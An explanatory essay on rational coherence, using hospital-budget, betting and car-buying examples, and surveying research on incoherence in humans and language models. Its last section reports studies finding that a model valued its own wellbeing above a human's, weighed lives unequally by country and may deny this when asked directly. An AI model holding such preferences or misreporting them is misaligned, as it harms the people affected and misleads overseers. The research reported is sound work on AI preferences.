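Even checking for contradictions takes a long time. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) describes someone who holds 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. These 3,000 beliefs form 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair, checking them all would take 156 eight-hour days. The paper gives over six years, which seems to be an arithmetical error. The check would also miss any conflict that involves three or more beliefs, like the one among Robert's exchange rates for three age groups. Nobody has found a general method for detecting such conflicts that stays fast as the number of beliefs grows.

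This standard can still be worth recommending to bounded agents, who have limited time, information and computing power, even though nobody can meet it. Part of the reason, as Thoma noted, is that the theory sets a standard for choices, not a procedure for making them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that calculating is itself an option, and one that takes time and effort. Someone who stops to work out whether to turn left or right generally does worse than someone who simply takes the better turning. Habits, plans and rules of thumb can therefore be good ways to maximise expected utility.

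A cut-off price is one such rule. Robert would need 499,500 comparisons to compare every pair of 1,000 options, but only 1,000 to compare each option with the cut-off price. He still needs a way to notice when his rules are failing. One way is to look for inconsistencies, which he can do without first working out everything he values.

### Inconsistency as a place to look

Suppose department X spends $2 million for each life it saves and department Y spends $200,000, both on similar patients. If Robert moves $2 million from X to Y, X saves one fewer life and Y saves ten more. But he has to pay for an audit to find this out, and if the audit costs $300,000, that money could have saved 1.5 lives in Y.

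| | X pays $2 million per life | X pays $220,000 per life |
|---|---|---|
| Lives lost in X | 1 | 9.1 |
| Lives saved in Y | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from the move | 9 | 0.9 |
| Cost of the audit in lives | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Net result | +7.5 | −0.6 |

In the second case, the departments are still inconsistent, but Robert would do better to leave them alone. In general, if X pays p per life, Y pays q, and an audit costing A dollars would let Robert move M dollars, the audit is worthwhile when

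M × (1 − q/p) > A

With the tenfold gap, moving about $333,000 is enough to justify the audit. With the smaller gap, he would have to move $3.3 million.

Robert has to decide on the audit before he knows the size of the gap. If these are the only two possible sizes, the audit is worth its cost as long as the chance of the tenfold gap is above about 7%. Even the smaller gap can justify the audit if the same budgets would otherwise continue for years, because that gap results in 0.9 lives lost each year, while Robert pays for the audit only once.

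To make this repair, Robert only needs to know that both departments save similar patients and that the move affects nothing else he cares about. He doesn't need to know how many old people a child is worth, or how he would trade lives against staff morale. A rough check may be enough to find the worst cases, since some measures in the American spending data cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as others.

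### Becoming less incoherent

If Robert can't remove every inconsistency, he needs a reason to think that removing a few will help. In a series of papers from 2000 to 2003, the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed measures of incoherence based on how much an opponent can be certain to win from someone with inconsistent probabilities. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) uses a measure of this kind, the largest guaranteed profit per unit of total bets. An opponent can win a guaranteed 15 cents per ticket from the bookmaker who priced heads at 60 cents and tails at 70 cents. Prices of 50 and 52 cents are still incoherent, but the guaranteed win is only one cent per ticket.

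The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have shown that approaching coherence can help even an agent who never reaches it. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* describes their central result, which is that moving an incoherent set of probabilities in a straight line towards the nearest coherent set makes it more accurate at every step, whatever turns out to be true. This holds for various measures of accuracy and distance.

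We can see it with the coin by measuring error as the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't:

| Probability of heads | Probability of tails | Error if heads | Error if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 0.650 | 0.450 |
| 52.5% | 62.5% | 0.616 | 0.416 |
| 45% | 55% | 0.605 | 0.405 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.980 | 0.180 |

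The second row is halfway between the first row and the third, which gives the coherent probabilities nearest to the first. The second row is still incoherent, but its error is smaller than the first row's however the coin lands. The last row is also coherent, but moving there from the first row would make an agent less accurate if the coin landed heads. So not every change that makes an agent's probabilities coherent is guaranteed to make them more accurate.

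Robert can also fix the inconsistency gradually. Each $200,000 he moves from department X to department Y saves 0.9 more people, even if the rest of the hospital's spending stays inconsistent.

Inconsistencies of the same size can do different amounts of harm in practice. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) studied computer models that update their predictions as data arrive. A coherent model's current prediction should equal the average of its possible later predictions, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose a model gives a patient a 60% chance of recovery, but its possible predictions after a blood test have a weighted average of 70%. By their formula, an opponent could guarantee a win of up to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of the model's initial wealth.

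In their experiments, the researchers used several formulas for choosing which data to collect next, with no opponent betting against the models. The formulas always select the same data for a coherent model, but they often selected different data for every approximate model. How much these differences mattered depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. Reason and colleagues call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict", which also fits Robert's audit.

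### The search for real losses

Arkes and colleagues doubt that incoherence harms people much. They searched the literature for evidence of losses and found very little. In 107 articles on money pumps and circular preferences, they found no one who had been repeatedly exploited.

They also looked for losses from preference reversals, in which people choose one thing but put a higher price on another. Suppose someone would rather have lottery ticket A than ticket B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell this person B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3. The person is $2 poorer and has no ticket. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether people lost money in this way, and they found that people learned quickly:

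- In one experiment, 33% of choices were reversals at first. The rate halved after three rounds of trading and fell below 5% after nine.
- In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.
- In a third, all but two of 54 participants had stopped making reversals after three rounds.
- In the fourth, reversals were already rare and did not become rarer, but the average cost of each one fell by 39%.

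Arkes and colleagues then asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence that made people poorer, sicker or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, but only one seemed worth a closer look. Its participants placed hypothetical bets that broke a rule of probability, and the study didn't test whether they would have kept doing so after losing money.

Arkes and colleagues add that the lack of evidence for losses doesn't show that there are none. Most of the studies didn't look for any. The trading experiments also give some support to the view that incoherence is costly. People lost money because their prices and choices were inconsistent, and most changed their behaviour once this became obvious, which suggests that they regarded the losses as real.

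Robert is less likely to learn in this way, because no trader takes his money and nobody tells him about the patients he could have saved. The search used terms from experiments on individual choice, such as "money pump" and "preference reversal", so it was unlikely to find studies of hospital budgets.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010) present a more direct challenge in *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*. They asked people at the 2006 meeting of the American Economic Association about the PSA test for prostate cancer. To be consistent, a person's answers had to satisfy Bayes's rule. If 3% of men have the cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also comes back positive for 10% of healthy men, then a man who tests positive has about a 20% chance of having cancer. Someone who accepts the first three figures but puts that chance at 50% is inconsistent.

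In one study, economists with inconsistent beliefs tended to be more accurate than average, and consistent ones were substantially less accurate. Arkes and colleagues report that a later version of the study, with 125 academics, found a correlation of exactly zero between consistency and accuracy. The most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

These results are compatible with De Bona and Staffel's theorem. The survey compares different people, who may know different amounts about cancer, while the theorem compares one person's beliefs before and after a repair. An economist who wrongly thinks the test is perfect can be entirely consistent, but a better-informed colleague wouldn't necessarily become less accurate by correcting a contradiction. The survey shows that consistency isn't a reliable guide to which of two experts to trust.

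Berg and colleagues also looked for economic losses from inconsistent beliefs and found none. But they found that social influences predicted whether people took the test, while beliefs about cancer risk didn't. If the economists weren't acting on their beliefs, inconsistencies in those beliefs would have had little chance to hurt them, whereas Robert does act on the prices he uses.

Another study that Arkes and colleagues describe measured how consistently more than 800 people chose across 72 problems. People who violated expected utility theory or made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk, household income and success in school. This is evidence against the idea that consistency makes people richer, but weaker evidence against the idea that it gets them more of what they want, since not everyone wants to maximise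 their earnings.

### When the better method is less coherent

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that bounded agents often have to give up some coherence to make better decisions. Thorstad, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, a short summary of the argument, gives the example of someone choosing between three automatic cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
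| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A simple rule is to buy the cheapest car and compare safety only if prices are equal. The buyer would then choose car C, with one star for safety, to save $1,200. A more sensible rule is to disregard price differences under $1,000. A buyer who follows this second rule prefers A to B and B to C, because the price differences are small and the safety differences are large. But the buyer also prefers C to A, because the price difference between them is large enough to count. The second rule takes better account of what matters, but it produces circular preferences.

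In Thorstad's full paper, a shopper carefully compares muesli and granola, chooses muesli, and then buys it every week out of habit. The manufacturer gradually shrinks the box and raises the price. Months later, the shopper compares the cereals again and switches to granola. Neither product has changed since the previous week, so this choice conflicts with last week's. A shopper who considered only quality every week would have chosen consistently but kept buying the overpriced muesli.

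Thorstad reconciles this with De Bona and Staffel by distinguishing beliefs from the methods that produce them. Their theorem shows that one set of beliefs is better than another, but it doesn't account for the work of getting from one to the other. A method that always produced coherent beliefs might be so crude that it made the beliefs less accurate. Thorstad concludes that bounded agents aren't always required to be as coherent as they can, and that we can't infer that someone is irrational just because they have been incoherent.

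The car buyer has a better rule. If a safety star is worth $500, the buyer can subtract $500 from a car's price for each star it has, which gives adjusted prices of $17,000 for A, $17,300 for C and $17,350 for B. This ranks the cars in that order, with no circle. An exchange rate is easy to use for three cars and two features, but much harder when there are dozens of features and the buyer has to investigate each one.

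A hospital can't reconsider every treatment each week, and forcing all its doctors to use one crude rule for the sake of consistency could do more harm than good. But it already records what its departments spend, and a price per life is easier to apply than most of the rules it would replace. It can let departments use different rules of thumb and then check for large gaps in what they spend per life saved.

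### Which way to repair an inconsistency

Grace has asked whether an incoherent agent has any reason, by its own standards, to become coherent. The pizza diner approved of every trade, so from the diner's point of view the lost penny bought a series of improvements. It isn't obvious why the diner should trust the preference for keeping the penny over the preferences that led to losing it.

She takes the problem further with an agent who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. This implies that the agent values $1 as much as $2. Further exchanges can connect other goods to these, until the agent is implicitly indifferent between almost everything. Becoming more coherent then looks no better than becoming less coherent. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

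Robert could have the same problem. If he treats one child as equal to two old people in one ward and to four in another, his exchange rates imply that saving two old people is as good as saving four. That conclusion should worry him only if he doubts each exchange rate more than he doubts that saving four is better. He almost certainly does, and if we showed him this implication, he would give up one of the rates before he gave up the idea that saving more people is better.

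This answers Grace's question for an agent who holds some preferences more firmly than others. As she notes, slightly incoherent people don't regard themselves as indifferent between everything, and they seem to become more coherent over time. But an agent that held all its conflicting preferences equally firmly would have no such reason to change. An outside observer could describe its losses, but the agent would have no more reason to count them as losses than as gains.

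Firm preferences can also be wrong. Suppose the hospital judges both departments by patients treated per dollar, and department X treats more because most of its work is minor. The hospital might then move $2 million from Y to X. Nine more people would die, even though the hospital had applied one standard consistently.

In an example from Arkes and colleagues, someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, and a 1% chance that it does, is coherent. A second person, who puts the chance that it does at 99.9% and the chance that it doesn't at 1%, is incoherent because the two add up to more than 100%, but would support the right treatment. They cite an estimate that about 330,000 people died because a South African government that held a view like the first person's did not provide timely treatment.

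### Coherence in AI systems

Yudkowsky predicts that capable AI systems will look coherent to us, even if a more capable observer could still find inconsistencies. Competition may weed out exploitable agents, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives training as another reason to expect coherence. Developers score many AI agents' actions with a numerical reward, which is an explicit objective. Levine adds that the trained agents often don't adopt this reward as their own goal, and that an ideal utility maximiser is assumed to have unlimited computing power.

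Many inconsistencies may also survive competition. As with Robert's audit, removing an inconsistency is worthwhile only if the agent loses more by keeping it than by fixing it. Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences could also avoid exploitation, and developers may want some gaps in a system's preferences, for example so that it falls back on a safe default instead of ranking options it doesn't understand. Thorstad points out that incoherence is a notable scientific finding in rats but not in humans, who seem to be both the most sophisticated animals and the least coherent.

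On at least some tests, language models show the opposite trend. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers gave each outcome an average utility and a range of variation around it, then tested how well these numbers predicted the models' choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger, more capable models. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes.

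Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility of gambles with the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. The two matched more closely in more capable models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

To find exchange rates between lives, they asked about different numbers of people in different countries and fitted a curve to each country's results:

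U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b vary by country. Two groups are worth the same when their utilities are equal. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues say the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

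These preferences could be coherent and still appalling. The shape of the curve would also lead to choices that Robert would reject, even between people from the same country, because each doubling of the number saved adds the same value. An expected utility maximiser with this curve would be indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and a coin toss between saving 100 and saving 10,000, even though the toss saves 5,050 people on average.

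Such exchange rates can change with the task a model is given. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices while asking them to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. The money a model would give up for a human life nearly doubled from one task to another.

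The most capable of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most sensitive to the task. For six of seven world regions, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. With no writing task, it did so for none of them. Its preferences might have changed, or it might have been predicting what the person who wanted the essay would say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to determine which. Either explanation is a problem for someone using such a model to help allocate a budget. If two wards described their work differently and got exchange rates that differed by a factor of 2.5, the hospital could waste lives even if the model's answers to each ward were consistent.

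Mazeika and colleagues' method can also hide some inconsistencies. They presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked whichever option came first would appear indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* separates consistency about the content of options from sensitivity to irrelevant features, such as position, and finds that models do much better on the first. Ajayi and colleagues used Mazeika and colleagues' list of outcomes to build their test, in which models often failed to choose a statement more frequently when it improved.

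Wang and colleagues found the same link between capability and coherence when models actually chose between tasks. It is less clear how much these preferences affect models' other behavior. Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to improve models' performance by using their preferences and found no reliable effect.

Andrews reviews other tests, several of which found inconsistencies that opponents could exploit. One 2026 study found that language models often violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but did so less when they reasoned for longer. A 2025 study of forecasting found that models with more consistent predictions were also more accurate, unlike the economists in the cancer survey. In a third study, training models to forecast real events made their predictions more consistent, even though the researchers rewarded only accuracy. This partly supports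 Yudkowsky's expectation that optimising for results also removes incoherence.

Andrews also proposes using coherence tests in training, by penalising a model according to how far its answers are from fitting any set of probabilities or any utility function. Developers could generate the test questions automatically without knowing the right answers, but the penalty therefore wouldn't show whether the model's beliefs are true or its goals are good. Andrews warns that a model could pass every test with terrible beliefs and goals.
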